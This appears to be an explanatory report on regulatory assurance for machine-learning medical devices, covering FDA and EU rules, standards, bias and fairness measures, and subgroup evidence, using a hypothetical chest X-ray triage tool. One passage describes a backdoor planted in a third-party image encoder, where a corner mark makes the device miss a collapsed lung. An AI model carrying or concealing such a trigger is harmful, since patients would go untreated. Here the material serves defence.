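# Assurance of machine learning in regulated medical devices: bias, third-party models and backdoors

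## Machine learning in medical devices and what assurance means

Machine learning produces software that derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Medical device makers use it mostly to interpret images and signals, such as brain scans and heart traces. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first device of this kind in 1995 and has now authorised about 1,450, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

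Assurance is a reasoned argument, supported by evidence, that a device is acceptably safe and works for its intended use, meaning the medical purpose, patients, users and setting for which the manufacturer offers it. Nobody can check a learned model line by line, as an engineer might check the code of an infusion pump, so the manufacturer has to argue for the model's safety largely from test results. Sometimes the manufacturer has to do this for a model that another organisation partly trained.

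A hypothetical software product flags collapsed lungs (pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall) on chest X-rays from emergency departments, so that a radiologist reads those images first. The manufacturer downloaded an image encoder, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers summarising what it shows. Another organisation had trained the encoder on a large and varied set of images. The manufacturer then trained its own small classifier to convert the numbers into a score for collapsed lung, and the software flags any image whose score passes a threshold. The encoder is a foundation model, meaning that its developer trained it on broad data and others adapt it to many tasks. It is also a third-party model, because someone other than the device manufacturer made it.

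### When software counts as a device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which roughly means diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from this definition, including hospital administration tools, electronic patient records, general wellness apps, and programs that only store, transfer or display certain data. It also excluded some decision support software for clinicians, provided that, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. That last exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray product is a device. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), whether software is a device also depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends.

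The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) distinguishes the device from its AI function and from the model inside it. The AI-enabled device is the whole product. An AI-enabled function is a part of the product that uses one or more models for a medical purpose. A model is a mathematical construct that produces a prediction from new data. In the X-ray product, the model is the encoder together with the classifier, and the function is the flagging of suspect images. The device includes both, along with the software that fetches images from the hospital's archive, the screen that displays the flag, and the instructions for use.

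These distinctions matter because the regulator authorises devices rather than models. If a developer posts an image encoder on a public website and offers it for no medical purpose, the encoder is not a device, and the FDA has no reason to review it. The manufacturer is responsible for showing that the encoder works inside the X-ray product. A device can also be bad even when its model is good, for example because the threshold is wrong for the clinic or the flag appears on a screen that nobody watches. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators work out common approaches, makes a similar distinction in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). In the draft, collecting data and tuning concern the model, while other steps concern the device that incorporates it.

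### Routes to market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI-enabled devices fall into Class II and reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance. The FDA says an AI-enabled device can be equivalent to a conventional one with the same intended use if, among other conditions, it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A novel device of low or moderate risk can go through a De Novo classification request. Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence from the manufacturer. Software that flags collapsed lungs is already on the US market, so the X-ray product would most likely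 take the 510(k) route.

The EU has no central agency that does the FDA's job for devices. Instead, a manufacturer usually hires a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation and, if satisfied, issues the certificate the manufacturer needs before putting the CE mark on the device. Manufacturers of some Class I devices may certify their own products. Most AI software does not qualify, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

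Review before a device is sold also differs between the two systems. In a 510(k) review, the FDA looks at the performance results that the manufacturer's quality system produced, but it generally does not assess whether the manufacturer complies with FDA quality rules.

### Three standards

Manufacturers in Europe and North America rely on the same international standards. ISO 13485 covers quality management, which includes how a company controls its documents, suppliers, design changes and complaints. For AI-enabled devices, the IMDRF draft extends this to tracking which training data and model version went into a product.

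ISO 14971 covers risk management. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, puts controls in place, and judges whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. For the X-ray product, one entry would be a missed collapsed lung, with delayed treatment as the harm. Another would be a false alarm that pushes a different urgent patient down the queue.

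IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, from planning and design through testing, release and maintenance. It uses the term SOUP (software of unknown provenance) for components that were not developed for the device or that lack adequate development records. The standard dates from 2006, when medical software was code that people had written.

None of the three sets a minimum accuracy for a device. They describe how a manufacturer should organise its work and reasoning, and the manufacturer has to argue for each device what level of performance is good enough.

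### What binds a manufacturer

Statutes and regulations are legally binding. In the United States, they include the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the FDA's quality rules (21 CFR Part 820). In Europe, they include the MDR and the AI Act.

A standard is voluntary unless a law makes it mandatory. ISO 13485 became mandatory in the United States on 2 February 2026, when Part 820 incorporated the 2016 edition by reference. The FDA recognises ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 but does not require them, so a manufacturer may declare conformity to them as part of its evidence or satisfy the law in some other way. In the EU, a product that meets a harmonised standard, one whose reference the Union has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

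Guidance has less weight. Final guidance sets out the FDA's current thinking, and the word "should" in it marks a recommendation. Recent examples are the August 2025 guidance on planning changes to AI-enabled devices in advance and the February 2026 guidance on cybersecurity. A manufacturer can depart from either, but must then persuade reviewers that its alternative satisfies the law. Draft guidance has even less weight because it is a proposal on which the agency wants comments, and a discussion paper has less still. The law firm Katten notes that the discussion paper on generative AI, for which the FDA (2026) invited feedback in August, is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The IMDRF framework is outside this ranking because it states that it is neither regulation nor guidance.

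The FDA's January 2025 document on AI-enabled devices is still a draft. In its plans for fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of documents to publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The draft's recommendations, including those on testing a device in different groups of patients, are not binding, but they are good evidence of what reviewers will ask for.

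### The EU AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

European manufacturers are also subject to the AI Act, in force since August 2024. It places duties on "high-risk" AI systems on matters such as data governance, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU safety laws, including the MDR, and needs an outside assessment. Most AI-enabled medical devices need assessment by a notified body, so most count as high-risk.

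The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Existing notified bodies may, under certain conditions, assess devices against the AI Act for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the duties begin, by which time the notified bodies will presumably need a designation under the AI Act itself.

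Industry associations had wanted the AI requirements to apply to medical devices only through the MDR. The legislators made a similar change for machinery but not for medical devices. They gave the European Commission power to limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection, but manufacturers will have to satisfy both regimes until the Commission uses that power.

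In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the MDR. Under the proposal, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The European Parliament's public health committee has backed a version that keeps most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations with an obvious interest in outside testing, warned on 3 December 2026 that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The reform is not yet law, so manufacturers have a firm date for duties that may change before then.

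### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Whatever the route, the manufacturer's argument has the same parts. It makes a claim, offers evidence, and relies on assumptions without which the evidence would not support the claim. For the X-ray product the claim might be that the device finds at least 85% of collapsed lungs in adults who come to an emergency department. The evidence is a test on 1,000 patients. The assumptions are more numerous and easier to overlook:

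- The radiologists who decided which test patients had a collapsed lung were right.
- The test patients resemble those whom the device will meet in use.
- The hospital runs exactly the model that the manufacturer tested.
- None of the test X-rays was already among the images on which the encoder's developer trained it.

A manufacturer can replace some of these assumptions with evidence. It can ask a second panel of radiologists to label the images again, or compare a digital fingerprint of the installed model with that of the tested one. It may have no way to check the last assumption if the encoder's developer never published the training data. In that case, the manufacturer has to say honestly that it is still an assumption.

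Engineers divide evidence gathering into verification and validation. Verification checks that the product meets its specification, for example that the software reads an X-ray file the right way up or returns a result within 30 seconds. Validation checks that the product serves its intended use, in this case picking out collapsed lungs among real emergency patients. The X-ray product could pass every verification test and still fail validation if the specification set the wrong requirements.

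Machine learning engineers use "validation" differently from regulators, to mean comparing versions of a model and adjusting its settings. They commonly split their data into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set for these comparisons, and a test set that they keep for the end. Suppose the X-ray team tries 50 versions and keeps the one that scores best on its validation set. That version won partly because it was better and partly because it happened to suit those patients, so its validation score will tend to overstate how well it performs on others. A data scientist's "validation accuracy" can therefore be a figure that a regulator should not accept as validation.

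In its draft guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers not to use the word "validation" for training or tuning in their submissions. It calls both "development" and reserves "test data" for verification and validation. It defines validation as Part 820 did in 2025, as objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use.

### Reading a test result

Of the 1,000 patients in the X-ray product's test, 100 have a collapsed lung. The device finds 90 of them and correctly clears 810 of the other 900.

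| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device flags | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Device clears | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition, here a collapsed lung, whom the device flags, or 90 / 100 = 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, or 810 / 900 = 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, or 90 / 180 = 50%. Half of the alarms are false, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, because patients without the condition outnumber those with it by nine to one.

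Accuracy, the share of all patients the device classifies correctly, is also 90% here, but it is close to useless. A device that never flagged anyone would also score 90%, because it would be right about the 900 healthy patients.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. In a hospital where 20 of every 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, a device with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 18 of them and 98 patients without one, so about 16% of its alarms would be correct. The positive predictive value measured in a test applies only where the condition is about as common as it was in the test.

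These figures are averages over the whole test, which can hide both bias and a backdoor. Bias is a systematic difference in a device's performance between subgroups of patients that can lead to unequal harm or benefit. Suppose that 20 of the 100 patients with a collapsed lung had their X-ray on a portable machine, and that the device found 12 of those 20 and 78 of the other 80. Sensitivity is then 60% for the first group and 97.5% for the second, but still 90% overall. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that changes its output when a particular feature, the trigger, is present, but leaves it normal on ordinary inputs. Suppose that someone tampered with the encoder before the manufacturer downloaded it, so that a small mark in the corner of an X-ray makes the device clear the patient. If no test image carries the mark, the device still finds 90 patients and clears 810, and no way of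 splitting the results would reveal the backdoor, although splitting them by machine would reveal the bias. Both problems can come from data or models supplied by others, and the IMDRF draft recommends control over data suppliers and labellers as a safeguard against both unwanted bias and poisoned data.

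## Bias as a source of patient harm

In its test, the X-ray product missed ten collapsed lungs, eight of them on portable X-rays. Hospitals mostly use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray room, so the product does worst for the patients a delay is most likely to harm.

### What counts as bias

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines bias as a difference in performance between groups. The European standards committee CEN (2026) circulated the final draft of ISO/TS 24971-2, which explains how to apply the risk management standard ISO 14971 to machine learning. The draft defines bias more broadly, as any systematic difference in the treatment of some people, groups or objects compared with others. Both definitions apply regardless of anyone's motives. The broader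 one includes differences nobody would object to, such as separate reference ranges for children, so the narrower one is more useful for judging a device.

Some measured differences in accuracy between demographic groups are only random error. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, gave 286 published radiology cases to three general-purpose language models from 2025, changing only the patient's stated race and sex. They made 216 comparisons between races, found 10 statistically significant differences in accuracy, and concluded that the models were biased, but they did not correct for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% level, 216 comparisons would give about 11 significant results even if the models had no racial bias. The models may still have small biases, but this experiment doesn't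 show them.

Other gaps reflect a real difference in how common a disease is. If collapsed lung were twice as common in men as in women, a device that flagged about twice as many men as women could work equally well for both.

A hospital can also use a device unfairly even if the device itself is sound, for example by installing it only in its private wing. No change to the model would fix that, although ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

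### How bias arises

The simplest cause of bias is training data with too few patients of some kind. The X-ray manufacturer can count the portable images in its own training set, but not those the encoder's developer used in pretraining, the broad training a model gets before anyone adapts it.

*Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* shows how much the hidden pretraining stage can matter. The study compares two foundation models for retinal photographs. About 28% of the pretraining data for one came from people under 40 and 4% from people over 70. For the other, the shares were 1.5% and 52%. The models' overall AUCs for detecting diabetic eye disease did not differ significantly. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With a simple classifier on top, the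 model pretrained on younger people had an AUC 0.073 higher than the other model's among the young and 0.047 lower among the old. A manufacturer comparing only overall results would have had no reason to prefer either model.

Labels are another source of bias. Large X-ray collections usually get their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports. If doctors have missed a disease more often in some groups of patients, the labels wrongly record those patients as healthy more often, and a model trained on them learns to repeat the mistake. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn of this, and add that nobody had checked whether the labelling software works equally well for all groups. A test that uses labels from the same source won't reveal the problem, because the model and the labels are wrong about the same people.

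A label can also measure the wrong thing. The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* cites work by Obermeyer and colleagues on a widely used algorithm that underestimated the health needs of Black patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for need, but less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill.

Sometimes the bias comes from the measurements a model uses. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much of each colour gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and readings can be too high in people with dark skin. If a patient's true oxygen saturation is 88% but the oximeter shows 92%, a model that uses the reading to predict deterioration will underestimate the patient's risk. If the model's test also uses oximeter readings to decide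 who was short of oxygen, the error will not show up in the results. Sorting patients by skin tone to check for such errors is also hard. Dermatology researchers often use the Fitzpatrick scale, but according to *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, it was not designed as a general scale of skin tone, and comparative studies have questioned its validity and repeatability.

Models also learn shortcuts, which are correlations in the data with no clinical basis. A model may recognise which hospital an image came from, perhaps by a marking in the corner, and use that to predict disease. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions this as a known problem. If one hospital treats sicker patients, its marking predicts illness in the training data but misleads the model elsewhere. For the X-ray product, a more likely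 shortcut is the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that learned to spot drains would do well on images of patients already under treatment but miss the untreated patients the manufacturer built it for. An attacker could also plant a bias by tampering with the training data.

### From hazard to harm

ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to trace how a hazard (a potential source of harm) can lead through a sequence of events to a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard, and then to harm. For the X-ray product, the hazard is a wrong "clear" on a portable X-ray. The sequence begins with a training set that contains few portable X-rays. A patient arrives who is too ill to stand, so staff take the X-ray at the bedside. The model's score falls below the threshold, and the image stays in the ordinary queue. The hazardous situation is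 a patient with an untreated collapsed lung whose X-ray has not been prioritised for reading. The harm could be death if the trapped air starts to press on the heart.

If the manufacturer estimates the likelihood of this harm from an average, it can underestimate the risk for some patients. The device misses 10% of collapsed lungs overall but 40% of those on portable X-rays, so a risk file that gives only the overall figure would understate the chance of a miss on a portable X-ray by a factor of four.

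ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2 in June. It adds no requirements to ISO 14971, and it excludes language models and generative AI. According to the final draft from CEN, a manufacturer that can't estimate the probability of harm, as may happen with machine learning, should judge the risk by severity alone. So if an encoder's pretraining data is undisclosed, the manufacturer can't call a dangerous failure rare just because it doesn't know how often the failure happens.

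The draft applies ISO 14971's order of priority for risk controls. Safer design comes first, including checks on training data quality, followed by protective measures in the device, and then warnings and user training. For the portable X-rays, that means trying to improve the model before relying on a warning in the instructions.

The draft also describes a test for demographic bias in a diagnostic system. The tester submits a patient's record, then resubmits it with a different age or gender and compares the diagnoses. This could work for a model that reads those fields, but it would do little for the X-ray product, which takes no such input and can detect signs of age or sex from the image. A changed diagnosis may also be correct, since some conditions depend on demographics.

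The published specification includes a 15-row table of example hazards and controls, which covers bias among other topics. In *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), the testing and certification organisation NSF calls this table the specification's most practically valuable part, but complains that the specification identifies what manufacturers should worry about and rarely explains how much to worry or how to measure it.

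### Four measures of fairness

To measure bias, a manufacturer has to decide which performance figure should be equal across groups.

- **Equal sensitivity:** the device finds the same share of ill patients in each group.
- **Equal false positive rate:** it wrongly flags the same share of healthy patients in each group. This is the same as equal specificity.
- **Equal predictive value:** a flag is equally likely to be right in each group.
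- **Calibration within groups:** among patients to whom the model gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the disease, whichever group they belong to.

All four sound reasonable, but a device generally can't satisfy them together when the disease is more common in one group than in another. The formula for positive predictive value shows why:

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

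In its test, the X-ray product had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. At those rates, predictive value is 50% if 10% of patients have a collapsed lung and about 15.5% if 2% do. If these are two groups of patients at the same hospital, the device satisfies the first two measures but fails the third badly. Raising predictive value to 50% in the second group with the same sensitivity would require a specificity of about 98.2% there, and the first two measures would no longer both hold. The conflict is avoided only if the model makes no mistakes or the groups have the same prevalence.

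Calibration runs into the same problem. Imagine a simple model that gives every patient a risk of either 51% or 1%, is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and flags everyone at 51%. With 1,000 patients in each group, the results (rounded) are:

| | Group with 10% prevalence | Group with 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged (risk 51%) | 180 | 20 |
| Patients cleared (risk 1%) | 820 | 980 |
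| Collapsed lungs found | 92 of 100 | 10 of 20 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| Predictive value | 51% | 51% |

A given score indicates the same probability of a collapsed lung in both groups, and so does a flag. But the device misses 8% of collapsed lungs in the first group and about half in the second.

So the manufacturer has to choose, based on what each error does to a patient. The X-ray product determines who gets seen first. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a radiologist's time and may delay someone else, while a miss may leave a dangerous condition untreated. Equal sensitivity is therefore a sensible main target, with a limit on false alarms. If a flag led directly to a risky procedure, predictive value would matter more, because a patient in the low-prevalence group would otherwise be much more likely to undergo it unnecessarily. For a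 device that shows doctors a risk percentage, calibration matters most. Clinicians have to help make this decision, and they should make it before anyone sees the results. CEN's draft says a device's acceptance criteria should be set at the start of development, since test results could otherwise influence them.

### Experiments on medical models

In the best-known experiment on bias in chest X-ray models, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on three public collections, and on all three combined (707,626 images). They measured how often the models gave ill patients the label "no finding", meaning that the X-ray shows no disease. In the collection with the fullest patient data, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, this underdiagnosis was more common in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low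 incomes. It was often more common still in people who belonged to two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In the collection from the US National Institutes of Health, however, underdiagnosis was most common in men and patients over 80, though the result for patients over 80 came from very few images.

The researchers also tested whether the models were noisier for some groups. Noise should increase both kinds of error, but the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. The researchers took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. The pattern is evidence against noise, but the calibrated model in the table above produces it merely because one group is healthier, and patients under 20 in these collections were ill far less often than others. The researchers also found that the gaps tended to reverse, favouring women and the young, when they measured how often a "no finding"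 result was wrong. Differences in prevalence may therefore explain part of the gap, though patients whose illness the model misses can still be harmed.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that models can recognise a patient's self-reported race from images in which radiologists can't see it. On images from outside the training collection, AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. The researchers tested what the models might be using, but body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and disease labels gave at most 0.61. The models still worked on heavily filtered images, and usually on only one ninth of the picture. The result may not hold for every kind of image. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports much weaker recognition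 of race, which seemed to depend on other traits that differ between racial groups.

Removing the race field from a dataset doesn't remove information about race from the images. But a model that can infer a patient's race doesn't necessarily use it in a diagnosis. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* points out that researchers have much less direct evidence that models use race than that they can infer it.

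Foundation models that learn without labels can still be biased. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. On 666 images from Stanford's CheXpert collection, the model matched or beat three radiologists at detecting several conditions, with AUCs of about 0.92 to 0.94, but its rates of missed disease differed more between sexes, age groups and races than the radiologists' did. In a Spanish collection, the gap between women and men exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and the gap between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48.

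The comparison with radiologists is the most striking finding but has the weakest support. Only about 5% of the images in the full CheXpert collection show Black patients. If the test set had the same mix, the result for race would be based on roughly 36 images, and only some of those would show any given disease. The wider pattern of gaps has better support because it appeared in several large collections and in a second foundation model.

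*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) gives manufacturers who adapt an encoder more direct evidence that a more accurate add-on may not be fairer. The researchers kept the X-ray encoder Rad-DINO fixed and trained three kinds of add-on for eight labels, much as the maker of the X-ray product would. The most elaborate add-on draws on several layers of the encoder instead of only its final output. It improved AUC for all eight labels, including from 0.886 to 0.940 for collapsed lung, but it did not consistently narrow the gaps between groups. For pneumonia, the gaps between races tended to be larger than with the simplest add-on. When the researchers varied the layers, the version that carried the least information about race had some of the largest gaps. The study used one dataset and measured only AUC,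 which doesn't show what happens at the threshold a hospital would use.

### Ways of reducing bias

The obvious remedy is to collect more data from the group on which the model performs badly. For the X-ray product, that means more portable images with reliable labels. This works best when the cause is too little data, and it doesn't correct labels that are wrong for the group. If a third-party encoder discards the faint details that distinguish a collapsed lung on a portable X-ray, training the classifier on more data won't recover them, and the manufacturer would have to retrain or replace the encoder.

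If new data are hard to get, developers can reweight the data they have, so that errors on a small group count for more during training. They can also penalise a model when a patient's group can be predicted from its internal representation, or remove that information afterwards. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, took three foundation models' outputs for chest X-rays and erased the information about age, sex and race that a simple classifier could read. This reduced the gaps between age groups in how often disease was missed. They fitted the erasure on all their patients, including those in the test set, and present it as an analytical tool, not a fix ready for use.

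For models that accept text, developers can try adding the patient's demographics to the prompt. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in the preprint of the CheXzero study, asking for instance whether "this female patient" has pneumonia. The gaps shrank for some labels but not for pneumonia.

Separate thresholds take less work because they don't require changing the model. The manufacturer could lower the threshold for portable X-rays until the device also finds 90% of collapsed lungs on those images, and accept more false alarms. This is practical because the image file usually records the type of machine. Thresholds by race are much harder to defend. The device would have to know each patient's race, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that self-reported race has unclear boundaries and may vary with a person's circumstances. They add that each extra trait multiplies the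 number of thresholds and leaves fewer patients for setting each one.

The manufacturer can also narrow the intended use, which CEN's draft expressly allows when performance differs between patient groups. Excluding portable X-rays would be honest and would prevent false reassurance if hospitals followed the instructions, but it would also deny some of the sickest patients the device's help.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared six training methods by training 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic labels and four ways of grouping patients. Standard training left gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Some of the other methods nearly closed the gaps with little loss of AUC, as long as the test images also came from Boston.

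The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other places. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness often didn't carry over. In 5 of 16 combinations of label and patient grouping, including collapsed lung with patients grouped by sex and race together, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. A model trained at Stanford was about equally likely to call ill men and ill women healthy when tested there. On the Boston images, it made this mistake more often for both sexes, but the increase was larger for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

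A manufacturer with data from only one hospital therefore can't promise that its device will be fair at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that choosing the models whose internals revealed least about patients' demographics gave smaller gaps between patient groups at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the models with the smallest gap at the original one. This seems to conflict with the results of Gupta and colleagues, who saw large gaps where the information about race was weakest. However, one study trained whole networks, while the other trained only add-ons to a fixed encoder. Until someone reconciles the results, low demographic content is at best a reason to prefer one candidate model over another, and the manufacturer still has to measure the gaps where hospitals will use the device.

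### The case against equalising

A manufacturer can easily close the gap between groups by making a device worse. If it degraded the X-ray product until it found only 60% of collapsed lungs on every type of machine, as it does on portable ones, the gap would vanish and the device would miss 40 of the 100 patients instead of 10. A training method that rewards a small gap can produce a milder version of this. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this "leveling down" effect, and also found that their fairer models had drawbacks that AUC didn't reveal. For the "no finding" label, models with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger gaps in calibration and worse average precision. Separate thresholds can also make a device worse, because some groups' error rates can only be made equal by deliberately adding errors for one of them.

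There are two arguments for accepting some loss of overall performance to make a model fairer. The first is that the loss is often small. In tests on skin and eye images, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that giving up a little overall performance could make a model much fairer. The second is that errors can harm some groups more than others. A missed diagnosis may do more damage to patients whom doctors already tend to underdiagnose, since nobody else is likely to catch it. These arguments support accepting some loss for the better-served group only if the other group gains.

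The objection therefore applies strongly to making the gap itself the target, but much less to improving results for the worst-served group. Some training methods do the latter by giving most weight to whichever group the model currently serves worst. Some gap will usually remain because disease is harder to see in some patients, for instance at certain ages. A manufacturer can allow for that by setting a minimum performance level for every important subgroup and treating any remaining gap as a risk to explain. If the 85% sensitivity claimed for the X-ray product were a minimum for each type of machine, the device would fail on portable X-rays, and making it worse on other machines would not help it pass.

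## Evidence of performance in patient subgroups

A manufacturer that sets a minimum level of performance for every important subgroup has to show that its device meets each minimum, but most tests include too few patients to show this. Suppose that 80 of the 1,000 patients in the X-ray product's test are under 25, and that 8 of those 80 have a collapsed lung. The device finds 6 of the 8, so its sensitivity is 75%, below the minimum of 85%. If it had found one more, its sensitivity would have been 87.5% and it would have met the minimum. Regulators ask for subgroup results like this one, but they say little about how many patients the results should be based on.

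### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends that the patients in the test data resemble the device's intended patients in sex, age, race and ethnicity, disease severity, and the equipment and type of hospital that produced their data. One hospital is generally too few, and the draft suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A manufacturer that tests on foreign patients should explain how those patients and their medical care compare with those in the United States.

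The test data should also be independent of the training data, which generally means that they come from different hospitals and that the developers never see them. If one hospital supplied both the training and test images for the X-ray product, a model that had learned to spot chest drains instead of collapsed lungs would do well in the test, probably in every subgroup. The manufacturer can ensure that the test images are also new to the borrowed encoder by using images taken after the encoder's release.

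Under the draft, the manufacturer should finish its protocol and statistical analysis plan before the validation study starts, even if the study uses archived images. The plan should name the subgroups, which are generally defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment, and sometimes by the user's skill or the device's settings. Without a plan, a manufacturer could divide its patients in dozens of ways and report whichever divisions give the best results.

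Under the draft, if a manufacturer makes a specific performance claim about a subgroup, the subgroup has to be large enough to test that claim statistically. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs only "reasonable numbers" of patients in each subgroup, so that the results have some meaning. The draft doesn't say what a reasonable number is. A company that advertises its device for "adults" therefore needs less evidence about elderly patients than one that advertises how well its device works in the elderly, although both will sell to the same hospitals. The FDA has a practical reason to be lenient, since a test with enough patients in every subgroup could be enormous.

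### Which requests are binding

| Source | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft of January 2025 | Planned subgroup results with confidence intervals | Recommendation, still in draft |
| US special controls for radiology triage software | Enough cases from important groups to estimate performance in each | Binding |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Clinical evidence suited to the device and its target groups | Binding |
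| EU AI Act | Representative data, checks for bias, accuracy for specific groups | Binding on most AI-enabled devices from 2 August 2028 |
| IMDRF good practice principles | Representative and independent test data, attention to subgroups | Not binding |

The general US rules don't mention subgroups. A public 510(k) summary must be detailed enough to explain why the FDA found the device substantially equivalent, and the labelling must let a clinician use the device safely for its purpose. ISO 13485, which US law now incorporates, requires manufacturers to validate their designs and, where appropriate, to justify their sample sizes. A 2022 law also requires studies of certain devices to have diversity action plans, which set out whom each study will enrol.

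The strictest rule for the X-ray product comes from special controls, which are binding requirements the FDA can attach to a type of Class II device. The controls for radiology triage software, in 21 CFR 892.2080, require a test set with sufficient cases from important groups to give performance estimates and confidence intervals for each group. Examples in the regulation include patients with associated diseases and images acquired in different ways, which would cover portable X-rays. The regulation doesn't define "important" or "sufficient", so the manufacturer and the reviewer still have to agree on how many cases are enough. Other types of device have their own controls or none, and a manufacturer should check these before relying on general guidance. The FDA also writes guidance for single types of device, though slowly. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a document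 on the evidence for pulse oximeters as still "under construction".

The EU's MDR requires the manufacturer to justify the level of clinical evidence for its device and to specify the intended target groups in its clinical evaluation plan. The regulation has no general rule requiring manufacturers to report results by sex, age or race. But a notified body that doubts whether the X-ray product works in young adults can object that the evidence doesn't cover the whole target group.

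Article 10 of the AI Act is more explicit. It requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, with statistical properties suited to the people on whom hospitals will use the system. The manufacturer must examine the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and identify gaps. But Article 10 regulates data, and a model trained and tested on representative data can still perform badly in one group. Other parts of the Act require the technical documentation to give the degree of accuracy for specific groups, and the instructions for use to do so "when appropriate". The Act also allows manufacturers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but they may not have the data because many European hospitals don't routinely record ethnicity.

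The IMDRF's 2025 *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* principles cover the same topics in a few sentences each. They matter mainly because many regulators share them. The IMDRF's April 2026 draft builds on them and lists risks a manufacturer should manage, including poor performance caused by a lack of training data for certain demographic groups.

### What a small subgroup can show

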